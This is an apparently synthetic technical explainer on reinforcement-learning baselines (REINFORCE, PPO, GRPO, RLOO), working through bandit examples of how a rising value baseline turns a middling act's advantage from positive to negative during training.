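# How rising value baselines change which behaviours an agent is rewarded for during training

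## How training scores an act against a baseline

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring its acts and adjusting it so that high-scoring acts become more likely. Engineers use it to train game players, walking robots and language models. Before making the adjustment, most popular algorithms subtract a baseline from the score, which is an estimate of what the program currently earns on average. This kind of baseline rises as the program improves.

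The same reward can make a reply more likely at one point in training and less likely at another, because training compares the reward with an average. Suppose an assistant answers the same prompt many times during training, and the scoring rule gives any partly useful reply 0.5. Early in training, the assistant's replies to this prompt average 0.2, so a partly useful reply is 0.3 above the average and training makes it more likely. Late in training, the replies average 0.9. The scoring rule hasn't changed, so a partly useful reply still earns 0.5, but that is now 0.4 below the average and training makes the reply less likely.

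If the partly useful reply is just a worse version of a fully useful one, this is what the developer wants. The harder cases are acts that earn a middling reward but that people would still like the assistant to keep. One is caution, such as saying "I don't know" where a guess might have scored higher. Another is incidental helpfulness, which is useful work the agent does alongside its task that the reward wasn't written to target, such as pointing out a second bug next to the one the user asked about. Cooperation with other agents can be a third, when exploiting them earns more reward. Any of these might compare well with an early model's clumsy behaviour but poorly with a late model's polished behaviour. Whether the moving comparison trains them away depends on exactly what the algorithms compare.

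### Policy, value and advantage

Training changes the policy, the rule that gives the probability of each act in each situation. In modern systems the policy is a neural network. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the text the model has written so far, and the act is the next token, a word or a piece of one. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues that treating the whole reply as a single act suits language models better, because the reward arrives only when the reply is complete.

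The network does not produce probabilities directly. It produces an unbounded score for each act, its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. The probabilities must sum to one, so one act's probability can rise only if the total probability of the others falls.

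The reward is the number the agent receives, and the return is the sum of the rewards it collects from some moment onward, often with a discount that shrinks the later ones. Three further quantities build on the return. The value of a situation, $V^\pi(s)$, is the return the current policy $\pi$ expects from there on. The action value, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the return to expect after one particular act if the agent follows the current policy from then on. The advantage is the difference between them:

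$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

*Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, applies the same definitions to single tokens. It uses no discount and one reward at the end of the reply, so a token's action value is the expected final reward once the model has written that token.

Value is the average of the action values, weighted by how often the policy chooses each act. The advantages, weighted the same way, therefore average to zero at every stage of training. Unless all the acts the policy might take are equally good, some of them have a negative advantage, however good the policy has become.

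The opening example can be filled out with made-up probabilities that fit its averages. Suppose the assistant's replies come in three kinds, and treat each reply as one act:

| Kind of reply | Reward | Early probability | Early advantage | Late probability | Late advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless | 0 | 0.70 | −0.2 | 0.05 | −0.9 |
| Partly useful | 0.5 | 0.20 | +0.3 | 0.10 | −0.4 |
| Fully useful | 1 | 0.10 | +0.8 | 0.85 | +0.1 |

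The rewards have stayed the same, and only the probabilities have changed. This change raised the value by 0.7, which lowered every advantage by 0.7. Late in training, the partly useful reply is penalised in the sense that its advantage is negative, although its reward is positive throughout.

These replies end the episode, so their action values are fixed. In a longer task, an act's value also depends on what the policy does afterwards, so both the action value and the baseline subtracted from it can change during training.

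### The update rule

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, described the family of algorithms from which most current methods for language models descend. He named it REINFORCE, an acronym for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". The name spells out the formula. After the agent has sampled an act $a$ in situation $s$ and received reward $r$, each parameter $\theta$ of the network changes by

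$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r - b)\,\frac{\partial \ln \pi(a \mid s)}{\partial \theta}$$

The nonnegative factor is the learning rate $\alpha$, which sets the step size. The offset reinforcement is the reward minus the baseline $b$. The last factor, which Williams called the eligibility, is the direction to move the parameter to raise the log-probability of the act just taken. So the algorithm raises the log-probability of the sampled act when the reward exceeds the baseline and lowers it when the reward falls short, in proportion to the gap. Williams required that, given the situation and the current parameters, the baseline not depend on which act the agent sampled.

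With a softmax policy, each update changes the logit of the sampled act by $\alpha(r-b)(1-\pi(a))$ and the logit of every other act $c$ by $-\alpha(r-b)\pi(c)$. Suppose the assistant produces a partly useful reply early in training, with the value as baseline and a learning rate of 1. The logit for partly useful replies rises by 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, while the logits for useless and fully useful replies fall by 0.21 and 0.03. Late in training, the same reply lowers the partly useful logit by 0.36 and raises the fully useful logit by 0.34.

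A score is hard to interpret without a baseline. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) gives the example of a model that scores 0.7, which could be a strong result on a hard question or a weak one on an easy question. If the baseline is zero and no rewards are negative, sampling an act never lowers its logit, even if better acts were available. In the late example, sampling the partly useful reply would raise its logit by 0.45 and lower the better reply's by 0.43. Such errors cancel out over many samples. Williams proved that the average update follows the slope of expected reward for any baseline that meets his condition, including zero. But a single batch can differ from the average, and the usual reason for subtracting a baseline is to make each batch less noisy.

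*Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) calls a value baseline "a moving bar" and works out its effect in bandit problems, where there is one situation, a handful of acts and an immediate reward for each. It assumes an idealised setting in which rewards are deterministic and the baseline equals the policy's exact value. From some point in training onward, every sample then raises the probability of the best act, even when the agent sampled a different one. Without a baseline, if at least one inferior act earns a positive reward, the best act's probability keeps falling from time to time, however long training continues. Both versions still end up at the best act. Penalising a half-good reply late in training is therefore part of the baseline's purpose, and is a concern only where the reward ranks acts differently from how the people who wrote it would.

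### Three ways to get a baseline

No training algorithm has access to the policy's true value, so each one uses an estimate. The main methods differ mostly in where that estimate comes from.

The simplest baseline is a running average of past rewards. Williams gave a version, which he traced to Sutton's 1984 work, that mixes a fixed share of the latest reward into the old average at each step, so that old rewards gradually fade. Ahmadian and colleagues describe an even simpler version that averages all rewards since training began. It takes almost no computation, but it lags behind a policy that is improving. If the assistant's average reward climbed in a straight line from 0.2 to 0.9, the all-time average at the end would be 0.55, and the partly useful reply would get an advantage of −0.05 instead of its true advantage of −0.4. A single running average also pools easy and hard prompts, though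 Williams noted that the rule allows the baseline to vary with the input.

A second way is to train another network, called the critic, to predict the value of each situation. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known algorithm that uses a critic, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), for simulated robots and Atari games. PPO trains the critic alongside the policy to reduce the squared error of the critic's predictions. In one common form, the advantage estimate for an act adds up the rewards over the next stretch of steps, adds the critic's prediction for the situation where the stretch ends, and subtracts its prediction for the situation where the act took place. The sign of the advantage determines whether training favours raising or lowering the act's probability, and PPO uses clipping to limit how far one batch of samples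 can move the policy. With a typical setting, there is no further gain from raising the probability more than 20% above its level when the policy produced the sample, or from lowering it more than 20% below.

For language models a critic is expensive. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) notes that it is typically another model of about the same size as the policy, and that it is hard to train to be accurate at every token when only the last token receives a score. The paper's alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, drops the critic. For each prompt the current policy writes a group of $G$ replies, and their average reward becomes the baseline. The advantage of reply $i$ is

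$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the group's rewards spread. Verma works with a group of four replies to a mathematics question, two right and two wrong, with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5. Each reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages come out as +1, −1, −1 and +1.

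A partly useful reply's advantage depends heavily on the other replies in its group. If a reply with a reward of 0.5 is grouped with three that score 0, the mean is 0.125, the standard deviation is about 0.217, and the reply's advantage is about +1.73. If the other three score 1 instead, its advantage is about −1.73.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of these numbers but never their sign. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Variance*, report that later work found the division distorts the objective without improving results, and that some developers leave it out. They also describe the average reward per prompt as the most common baseline when a program checks the model's answers. The groups are often small, which makes the estimate of the value rough. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 replies per question, but Zeng and colleagues put the usual number at 16 or fewer,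 even in industrial training, because generating replies takes a lot of compute.

A similar method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), compares each reply's reward with the average reward of the other replies in its group. This baseline satisfies Williams's condition exactly, whereas a plain group mean does not, because it includes the reward of the reply being scored. The practical difference is slight. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes the two baselines as closely related. For a group of $G$ replies, the leave-one-out difference is always $G/(G-1)$ times the difference from the group mean, so in a group of four it is a third larger and has the same sign. Under RLOO, the partly useful reply gets +0.5 among the three useless replies and −0.5 among the three perfect ones.

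Developers who apply PPO or GRPO to language models usually add a KL penalty, which penalises the policy for moving away from the model that training started from. PPO includes the penalty in the reward for each token, so the critic learns to predict rewards that include it. GRPO, as *DeepSeekMath* defines it, applies the penalty separately, so it doesn't change the advantages. Both methods keep the policy closer to the starting model than the advantages alone would.

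The methods also differ in how finely they assign credit. A critic can give each token its own baseline, so in principle a sentence in the middle of a reply can have a different advantage from the sentences around it. When GRPO receives one reward per reply, it gives every token in the reply the same advantage. If a reply scores below its group's average, training pushes down the probability of everything in it, including a useful warning that had nothing to do with the low score.

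## When the same act is encouraged early and discouraged late

In the opening example, the partly useful reply's advantage changed sign during training, but the probabilities at each stage were assumed. We can most easily see whether training produces such a change by itself in a setting with one situation, a fixed reward for each act, and the average update instead of noisy samples. An act's action value is then its reward, and the situation's value is the policy's average reward.

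### An exact solution

This setting has an exact solution if training uses the natural gradient, a version of gradient ascent that measures the size of a step by how far the policy's probabilities move instead of how far its parameters move. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, point out that natural gradient ascent on softmax logits changes each act's probability $p_a$ at the rate

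$$\frac{dp_a}{dt} = p_a\,(r_a - V)$$

Here $r_a$ is the act's reward, $V$ is the value, and time $t$ is the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates, assuming small steps. This is the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory, which describes populations where strategies that earn more than the average become more common and the others become rarer. The term in brackets is the advantage, so an act's probability rises while its reward is above the value and falls once the value exceeds that reward.

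The value can only go up, because its rate of increase is the variance of the reward under the current policy, $\sum_a p_a (r_a - V)^2$, which is never negative. So an act's advantage can go from positive to negative but not back. As the value rises, it passes the acts' rewards in order, starting with the lowest.

To solve the equation, compare two acts. The value appears in both of their growth rates and cancels out of the ratio of their probabilities, which changes by a factor of $e^{(r_a - r_b)t}$. Since the probabilities must sum to one,

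$$p_a(t) = \frac{p_a(0)\,e^{r_a t}}{\sum_b p_b(0)\,e^{r_b t}}$$

Hennes, Morrill and colleagues note in *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) that online learning researchers use the same rule under the name Hedge, or exponential weights.

Take three acts with rewards 1, 0.6 and 0, and suppose the untrained policy chooses them 5%, 25% and 70% of the time. The formula gives:

| Time | Best act (reward 1) | Middle act (reward 0.6) | Worst act (reward 0) | Value | Middle act's advantage |
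|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 25% | 70% | 0.20 | +0.40 |
| 2 | 19% | 44% | 37% | 0.46 | +0.14 |
| 3.04 | 32% | 47% | 21% | 0.60 | 0 |
| 5 | 56% | 38% | 5% | 0.79 | −0.19 |
| 10 | 92% | 8% | 0.06% | 0.97 | −0.37 |

Training nearly doubles the middle act's share over the first three units of time. By time 10, it has cut that share to a third of its starting value, although the act's reward has been 0.6 throughout.

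The crossing point, where the middle act's advantage changes sign, depends on a balance between the other two acts. Number the acts 1 to 3 from best to worst. The value equals the middle act's reward when

$$p_1\,(r_1 - r_2) = p_3\,(r_2 - r_3)$$

The left side is how far the best act pulls the average above 0.6, and the right side is how far the worst act pulls it below. At the start these are 0.02 and 0.42. The middle act's own probability appears on neither side, so a popular middle act reaches its crossing point no later than an unpopular one if the other two acts start with the same odds against each other. Putting the exact solution into this condition gives the time:

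$$t^* = \frac{1}{r_1 - r_3}\,\ln\frac{p_3(0)\,(r_2 - r_3)}{p_1(0)\,(r_1 - r_2)}$$

In the example, the crossing point is $\ln 21$, or about 3.04. If the best act starts ten times rarer, at 0.5%, and the middle act takes up the difference, the crossing point moves to $\ln 210$, or about 5.35. The middle act then peaks at 81% instead of 47%. So when the best act is rarer at the start, the second-best act rises for longer and by more before it falls.

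Raising the middle act's reward from 0.6 to 0.95, closer to the best act's reward, delays the crossing point to about 5.6 and makes the later decline much gentler. The middle act's odds against the best act then take almost 14 units of time to halve, instead of 1.7.

### Ordinary gradient ascent

Most training uses the ordinary gradient. For a softmax policy with one logit per act, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the rate at which each logit $z_a$ moves:

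$$\frac{dz_a}{dt} = p_a\,(r_a - V)$$

This is almost the same as the replicator equation, but it describes the change in the logit instead of the probability. In the replicator version, each logit changes at a rate equal to the act's advantage. The extra factor of $p_a$ here favours acts that are already common. At the start of the example, the best act has an advantage of 0.80 and the middle act 0.40, so the best act's logit rises twice as fast under the natural gradient. Under the ordinary gradient, the best act's logit rises at 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04 and the middle act's at 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10.

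The middle act's logit still turns exactly at the crossing point. Its probability may not, because that also depends on what the other logits are doing. Hennes and colleagues give the rate, here with $A_a$ for the advantage:

$$\frac{dp_a}{dt} = p_a\Big(p_a A_a - \sum_b p_b^2 A_b\Big)$$

At the crossing point the middle act's advantage is zero, so only the best and worst acts contribute to the sum. Their probability-weighted advantages are equal and opposite, so the middle act's probability is already falling if the best act is more common than the worst, and still rising if it is less common. By the balance condition above, the best act is more common when the middle act's reward is more than halfway from the worst to the best, and the middle act's probability then peaks before the crossing point. If the reward is below halfway, the probability peaks after it.

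In a numerical solution of these equations for the example, with its reward of 0.6, the middle act peaks at about time 20 and the crossing point comes at about 21. The peak is 81%, much higher than before, because the middle act's head start has a larger effect. The middle act then declines more slowly, falling to 8% at about time 56 and to 1% at about time 148, compared with 10 and 15.5 in the replicator version. These times aren't directly comparable, since an engineer would choose a different learning rate for each method, but the decline is also slower relative to the training before it. Going from 8% to 1% takes more than one and a half times as long as all the earlier training under the ordinary gradient, compared with about half as long under the replicator equation.

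The slowdown happens because the rate at which an act's logit changes includes the act's own probability as a factor, so training suppresses an act more slowly as it becomes rarer. Mei and colleagues prove that the gap between the policy's average reward and the best available reward shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, and that no better rate is possible without changing the method. Barzdukas and colleagues prove for both kinds of gradient that the probability of every act with less than the highest reward still converges to zero. Any act that begins with a positive advantage and isn't the best must therefore reach a crossing point if training goes on long enough.

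The same factor slows recovery. Hennes and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, where the learner wins by choosing the same side of a coin as its opponent. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the time of the switch, the ordinary gradient has made tails so rare that its logit rises only slowly, even though tails now wins. Hedge adapts much sooner. When the researchers added a third option that always forfeits the round, the ordinary gradient's shortfall against the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the length of the game, while Hedge's stayed constant. If a developer changes the reward to bring back a behaviour that training has made rare, the behaviour is likely to return just as slowly.

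An act's probability can also fall while its advantage is still positive. In the example, this happens to the middle act only briefly, between times 20 and 21. Mei and colleagues give a more extreme case, with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. The policy first moves toward the second-best act, and the best act's probability falls for a while even though its advantage is the largest of the three. The policy needs more than 7,000 updates to move away from the second-best act. If the first two starting probabilities are swapped, the policy comes close to the best policy within 100 updates. In the replicator version, the swap would only move the second-best act's crossing point from time 7.4 to time 5.6.

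A tie in reward can have a similar effect. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that when two acts share the highest reward, the ordinary gradient keeps increasing the ratio of the more common act to the less common one, although neither ever has a negative advantage. (The replicator equation leaves that ratio unchanged.) Recording only how often a behaviour occurs therefore can't show that its advantage has turned negative.

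### Two acts are not enough

In all of these examples the act that rises and then falls has one rival above it and another below. This is necessary when action values are fixed. Suppose a policy chooses between only two acts, with action values $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, and picks the first with probability $p$. The first act's advantage is

$$A_1 = Q_1 - \big[p\,Q_1 + (1-p)\,Q_2\big] = (1-p)\,(Q_1 - Q_2)$$

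With only two acts, the better act's advantage is $(1-p)(Q_1 - Q_2)$, where $p$ is the probability of choosing it. Training doesn't change $Q_1 - Q_2$, and a softmax policy never gives either act a probability of exactly one, so this advantage shrinks towards zero as the policy improves but stays positive. The worse act's advantage, $-p\,(Q_1 - Q_2)$, is negative from the first update, however poor the policy is. If the worst act is removed from the example, leaving rewards of 1 and 0.6, the 0.6 act has an advantage of −0.004 even when the policy picks it 99% of the time.

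The argument extends to any number of replies if the reward has only two levels. Suppose a program gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and treat each whole reply as one act. Every correct reply has an advantage of $1 - V$, and every wrong one has an advantage of $-V$. As long as some replies are still wrong, a clumsy correct solution keeps a positive advantage, no matter how many elegant ones the model learns to write. A reversal requires either a third reward level or action values that change during training, which can happen when an act's value depends on what the agent does next.

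With more acts, the advantage is a sum of comparisons with every act the policy might have taken instead:

$$A_a = \sum_b p_b\,(r_a - r_b)$$

An act's advantage is the average amount by which its value exceeds that of the acts the agent might take, weighted by their probabilities. Early in training, the advantage can be positive because the agent still often chooses worse acts. As training shifts probability onto better acts, the advantage falls, and training begins to discourage the act once the better acts, weighted by their probability and how much better they are, outweigh the worse ones, weighted in the same way.

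Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, simulated this with random sampling in place of exact averages. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which a program can check.) Their policy had a common act with a middling reward, a rare act with a higher one, and a common act that earned nothing. At each step it drew two samples and used their average reward as the baseline. Early on, the middling act mostly came up alongside the worthless one, so it scored above the average and its probability grew, while the rare act's barely moved. Later, the rare act came up often enough to push the middling one below the average. The middling act's probability "first increases and then decreases", and the act replaces the worthless one as the one with a negative advantage. The pattern appeared for several choices of rewards and starting probabilities,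 and drawing more samples per step only made training steadier. Yao and colleagues add that this change of direction makes it a poor idea to carry over momentum from early updates.

The simulation shows that the reversal still occurs with sampling noise and a group-mean baseline. It is weaker evidence about the systems the paper is meant to explain, because those systems reward a finished answer with only 1 or 0. Yao and colleagues justify their graded rewards by citing the importance ratio, which multiplies the advantage during the update. This ratio is the factor by which a token's probability has changed since the policy produced the sample. But as they note in their appendix, it doesn't change the advantage's sign, so it can't turn one of two correct answers into a penalised middle option. Individual tokens differ from finished answers because a token's action value can lie anywhere between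 0 and 1 and shifts as the model learns.

Yao and colleagues also trained two language models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on mathematics problems. They tracked accuracy and entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probabilities, but did not track the rise and fall of any particular act. Their paper therefore shows the reversal only for three simulated acts.

### What a reversal requires

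The first requirement is that another behaviour earns more reward. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) gives an example of one behaviour displacing another in a language model. It measured how often Qwen2.5-7B wrote code as part of its reasoning on logic puzzles, before and after reinforcement learning. Rewarding correct answers made code less frequent, as earlier work had found for mathematics. Rewarding only the format of the answer, or giving rewards at random, had no significant effect. The paper suggests that rewarding correct answers steers the model away from code and towards reasoning in ordinary language.

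The random-reward result fits the equations well, since random rewards give every act the same expected reward and no act is better than another. But the counts show only that code use fell. If ordinary-language reasoning was already more successful when training began, and few replies did worse than the ones with code, then code's advantage was negative from the start rather than turning negative during training.

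The reversal also requires worse acts to be probable enough at the start. With rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0, the middle act starts with a positive advantage only if the best act is less than one and a half times as common as the worst. Developers usually apply reinforcement learning to models that are already competent, so on an easy prompt the best act may exceed that ratio before the first update. The middle act then becomes less likely throughout training. On a hard prompt, where most early replies fail, training may at first reinforce the middle act in the same model.

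Before the middling act is discouraged, the policy also has to find the better one. The equations above use exact averages, so the better act gains a little probability at every moment, even when it is very rare. In real training, the policy learns about an act's reward only by sampling it. If the better reply has a probability of 0.1%, fewer than 2% of groups of 16 replies will contain it. In the other groups, no reply is better than the middling one, so it never scores below the group's average. Yao and colleagues argue that acts this rare have almost no influence on training. If the policy never finds the better act, the middling one can go on to dominate without ever reaching its crossing point.

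Finally, training starts to discourage an act only if a better one is available in the same situation. The value in these equations is the average reward for one prompt, or one state of a game, not for all the agent's work. Suppose the best possible reply to a prompt earns a reward of 0.5. The value of that prompt can't exceed 0.5, so the reply's advantage never turns negative, even if the agent's average reward on other prompts rises to 0.95.

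Two features of real systems make situations less separate. First, prompts share the parameters of one network, so what a model learns on some of them can change its behaviour on others, as it did in language models that Barzdukas and colleagues built for the purpose. Second, a running-average baseline may pool all the prompts. If that baseline were 0.9, the best possible reply to the difficult prompt would score −0.4. But every other reply to that prompt would score at least as low, and a reply's probability depends on how its logit moves relative to those of the other replies.

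## What subtracting a baseline does and does not change

Williams proved that subtracting a baseline leaves the average update for each prompt unchanged, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the sampled action. This holds even for a running average that pools easy and hard prompts, which can misestimate the expected reward of every prompt.

The proof takes a few lines. In one situation, let $p_a$ be the probability of act $a$ and $Q_a$ its action value. The average update, leaving out the learning rate, is

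$$\sum_a p_a\,(Q_a - b)\,\nabla \ln p_a$$

where $\nabla$ stands for the derivatives with respect to all the network's parameters. Since $\nabla \ln p_a$ equals $\nabla p_a / p_a$, the baseline's share of this sum is

$$b\sum_a p_a \nabla \ln p_a = b\sum_a \nabla p_a = b\,\nabla \sum_a p_a = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

The baseline can move outside the sum because it is the same for every action. The result is zero because the probabilities sum to one whatever the parameters are.

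The same cancellation occurs in the logits. Suppose every act earns an extra reward of 0.5, and consider an act with a probability of 0.2. A fifth of the time, the agent samples that act, and the extra reward raises the act's logit by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The other four-fifths of the time, the agent samples something else, and the extra reward lowers the act's logit by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The average change is therefore 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.

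The proof holds even if the baseline is inaccurate. Pan, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) point out in *ABC* that the baseline can be any function of the situation. But the samples must come from the current policy, and the update must use the full return. PPO often replaces part of the return with the critic's prediction for a later situation. That prediction depends on the act, so its errors can bias the average update.

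### The reversal happens without a baseline

The proof implies that the baseline doesn't cause the reversal described in the previous section, at least on average. Take the example with rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0 at time 5, when the policy is past the crossing point and its value is 0.79. The table gives the change in the middle act's logit after each possible sample, with a learning rate of 1:

| Act sampled | How often | Change with no baseline | Change with the value as baseline |
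|---|---|---|---|
| Best (reward 1) | 56% | −0.38 | −0.08 |
| Middle (reward 0.6) | 38% | +0.37 | −0.12 |
| Worst (reward 0) | 5% | 0 | +0.30 |
| Average | | −0.074 | −0.074 |

Without a baseline, sampling the middle act always raises its logit. The logit still falls on average, as it does with a baseline, because the agent samples the best act more often and each of those samples lowers it. Early in training, when the best act was rare, the logit rose on average with or without the baseline.

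The general formula shows where the change of sign comes from. With no baseline, the average change in an act's logit is

$$p_a(1-p_a)\,r_a - p_a\sum_{c \neq a} p_c\,r_c = p_a\,(r_a - V)$$

The value appears on the right-hand side even though the algorithm never subtracted it. This is because softmax probabilities sum to one, so rewarding one act makes all the others less likely. The reversal therefore happens because the other acts improve, and the baseline makes it visible in single updates. If a developer removed the baseline to protect cautious replies, those replies would still become less likely on average.

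### Two baselines with the same noise

The proof covers the average of one update from one policy. A training run follows a single sequence of sampled updates, and each update changes the policy that generates the next samples. Two baselines with the same average update can therefore produce different policies.

Noise is the usual explanation for any difference between baselines. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment designed to rule that explanation out. The variance of the update is a quadratic function of the baseline, so it has a minimum at some baseline $b^*$ and rises equally on both sides. Baselines of $b^* + 0.5$ and $b^* - 0.5$ therefore give updates with the same average and the same variance.

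The test was a bandit with three actions, which gave rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The starting policy chose the best action about 0.6% of the time, the second-best 12% and the one with no reward 88%. It was trained with natural gradients 15 times with each baseline. With the low baseline, the policy quickly settled on a single action, which in some runs was the second-best one. With the high baseline, every run reached the best action, though sometimes more slowly.

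The difference comes from the sign of the reward minus the baseline. In this version of the natural gradient, a sample changes only the sampled act's logit, by $\alpha(r-b)/p$. A low baseline makes $r-b$ positive for most acts, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever it just tried. A high baseline makes $r-b$ negative for most acts, so the agent becomes more likely to try something else. Chung and colleagues call the first behaviour committal and the second non-committal.

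Some runs with the minimum-variance baseline also ended at the second-best act. Chung and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the policy starts by choosing all three acts equally often. The baseline is then about 0.57, so sampling the 0.7 act makes that act more likely. As the act becomes more common, the baseline falls towards 0.5, so each further sample reinforces the act again. There is a positive probability that the agent chooses it forever. With any fixed baseline between 0.7 and 1, the policy reaches the best act with probability one despite the higher variance, because sampling then makes only the best act more likely.

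The value baseline also starts at 0.57, but it rises towards 0.7 as the policy concentrates on the 0.7 act, so each further sample of that act reinforces the act less. In the original experiment, every run with the value baseline reached the best act, but so slowly that the researchers doubled the number of steps in a repeat with 40 runs.

Failures are easiest to produce with an extreme baseline. In a bandit with two acts worth 1 and 0, Chung and colleagues set the baseline to −1, lower than any reward the agent could receive. They did 100 runs at each of three increasing step sizes, and 5%, 14% and 22% of the runs settled on the act worth 0. They also prove that with the ordinary gradient, the policy in a two-act bandit reaches the better act whatever the baseline, as long as the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, though it can stay near the wrong act for a long time first.

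The evidence is more mixed in tasks with several steps. Chung and colleagues trained agents in a grid of four rooms, with goals worth 0.6 and 0.3 near the start and a goal worth 1 in the furthest room. With natural gradients, low baselines made the agents' behaviour lose variety sooner, and the lowest left them unable to reach any goal. High baselines gave better returns, though the agents didn't fully settle on the best route. With ordinary gradients, the same baseline shifts made little difference. When the researchers scaled the shifts to the size of the updates, the higher baseline kept behaviour more varied but lowered the returns.

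### How fast an agent commits

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, turned committal behaviour into a number. Imagine that the agent happens to sample the same act $a$ at every step. The committal rate measures how quickly the probability of doing anything else disappears:

$$\kappa(a) = \sup\Big\{\alpha \ge 0 : \limsup_{t\to\infty}\; t^{\alpha}\,[1-\pi_t(a)] < \infty\Big\}$$

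The committal rate is 1 if that probability shrinks like $1/t$, 2 if it shrinks like $1/t^2$, and infinite if it shrinks exponentially.

When the chance of trying something else falls like $1/t$, a committal rate of 1, the chances add up to infinity over time, so the agent is certain to try something else eventually. When the rate is above 1, as with $1/t^2$, their sum is finite, and the agent may never try anything else again. Mei, Dai and colleagues prove that an algorithm can be sure of reaching the best act only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every inferior act.

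A low committal rate doesn't guarantee that the policy converges. If the baseline is higher than the best reward, natural gradient updates make every sampled action less likely. The committal rate is then zero, but the policy keeps shifting between actions without settling on one.

With positive rewards and no baseline, the natural gradient has an infinite committal rate, while the ordinary softmax gradient has a rate of 1. Mei, Chung and colleagues (2023) prove in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* that using the value as the baseline lowers the natural gradient's rate to 1. As act $a$ comes to dominate, the policy's value approaches $r_a$, so the advantage of $a$ approaches zero. Repeatedly sampling $a$ then raises its logit roughly in proportion to $\log t$ instead of $t$.

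They find that this restraint, more than any reduction in noise, explains why the value baseline works with natural gradients. With or without the baseline, the variance of the updates grows without limit as the policy approaches certainty. Yet with the value baseline and suitable step sizes, the policy converges to the best action with probability one, and its average shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to $1/t$.

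Pan and colleagues note that an exact value baseline isn't guaranteed to lower the variance. In a bandit with two acts worth 1 and 0, it raises the variance once the policy chooses the better act more than two-thirds of the time. The baseline that minimises variance in this bandit is the probability of choosing the worse act, which falls as the policy improves, while the value rises.

With the value as baseline, samples of a dominant but inferior act start to count against it only after its crossing point, which can take a very long time to reach. In one simulation with 20 acts and very noisy rewards, the best act had an average reward of about 0.97 and the second-best 0.95. The policy initially chose the second-best act 88% of the time and took about 8 million updates to escape that preference.

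### What happens when the critic lags

These proofs assume that the algorithm is given the true value. Mei, Chung and colleagues leave estimated baselines an open question, but training with a critic always involves an estimate, which tends to lag behind a changing policy. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives a standard version of the algorithm in which the critic moves towards each observed return with its own step size. Pan and colleagues point out that the critic also learns from replies written before the latest policy update, although it will be used to evaluate the updated policy.

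If the policy's value rises by 0.002 per update and the critic closes 1% of its gap to that value each time, the critic ends up about 0.2 too low. Suppose the true value is 0.7 and the critic predicts 0.5. An act worth 0.6 should have an advantage of −0.1, but its samples get +0.1. So a lagging critic can keep reinforcing samples of a middling act after the act's crossing point, even though the average update already lowers the act's logit.

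An accidental habit can benefit in the same way. Suppose a model opens 90% of its replies with a stock phrase that has no effect on the reward. The phrase's true advantage is zero, but if the critic is 0.2 too low, replies score +0.2 on average with or without the phrase. If we treat the opening as a choice between two acts, the phrase's logit rises by 0.02 nine times out of ten and falls by 0.18 the tenth time. These changes cancel on average, consistent with the proof. Over a short run, though, the phrase usually becomes more likely, and which habit benefits depends partly on chance.

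A critic that is 0.2 too high has the opposite effect. The phrase's logit falls by 0.02 nine times out of ten and rises by 0.18 the tenth time. Nearly everything the agent samples scores below the baseline, including acts that are better than average by less than 0.2. A critic can be too high because its initial estimate was optimistic, or because the policy got worse faster than the critic could adjust.

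When rewards are only 1 or 0, a lagging baseline changes how much a model learns from its successes relative to its failures. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) works out the weights for a baseline that is off by a fixed amount. If a model succeeds 90% of the time and the baseline is exactly 0.9, each success gets a weight of 0.1 and each failure −0.9. If the baseline has lagged at 0.6, the weights become 0.4 and −0.6, so each success has four times its correct weight. The lag adds 0.3 to every weight, but most of the effect cancels out in a large batch of fresh samples. The effect matters more when batches are small or steps are large.

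### Stale samples change the average too

The cancellation also fails when the samples come from an older version of the policy, which often happens in large training runs because generating replies is slow. If the old policy chose an act with probability $\mu_a$ and the current one chooses it with probability $\pi_a$, then subtracting $b$ changes the act's average logit update by $b(\pi_a - \mu_a)$. A positive baseline therefore pushes down acts that have become rarer since the agent collected the samples and pushes up acts that have become more common.

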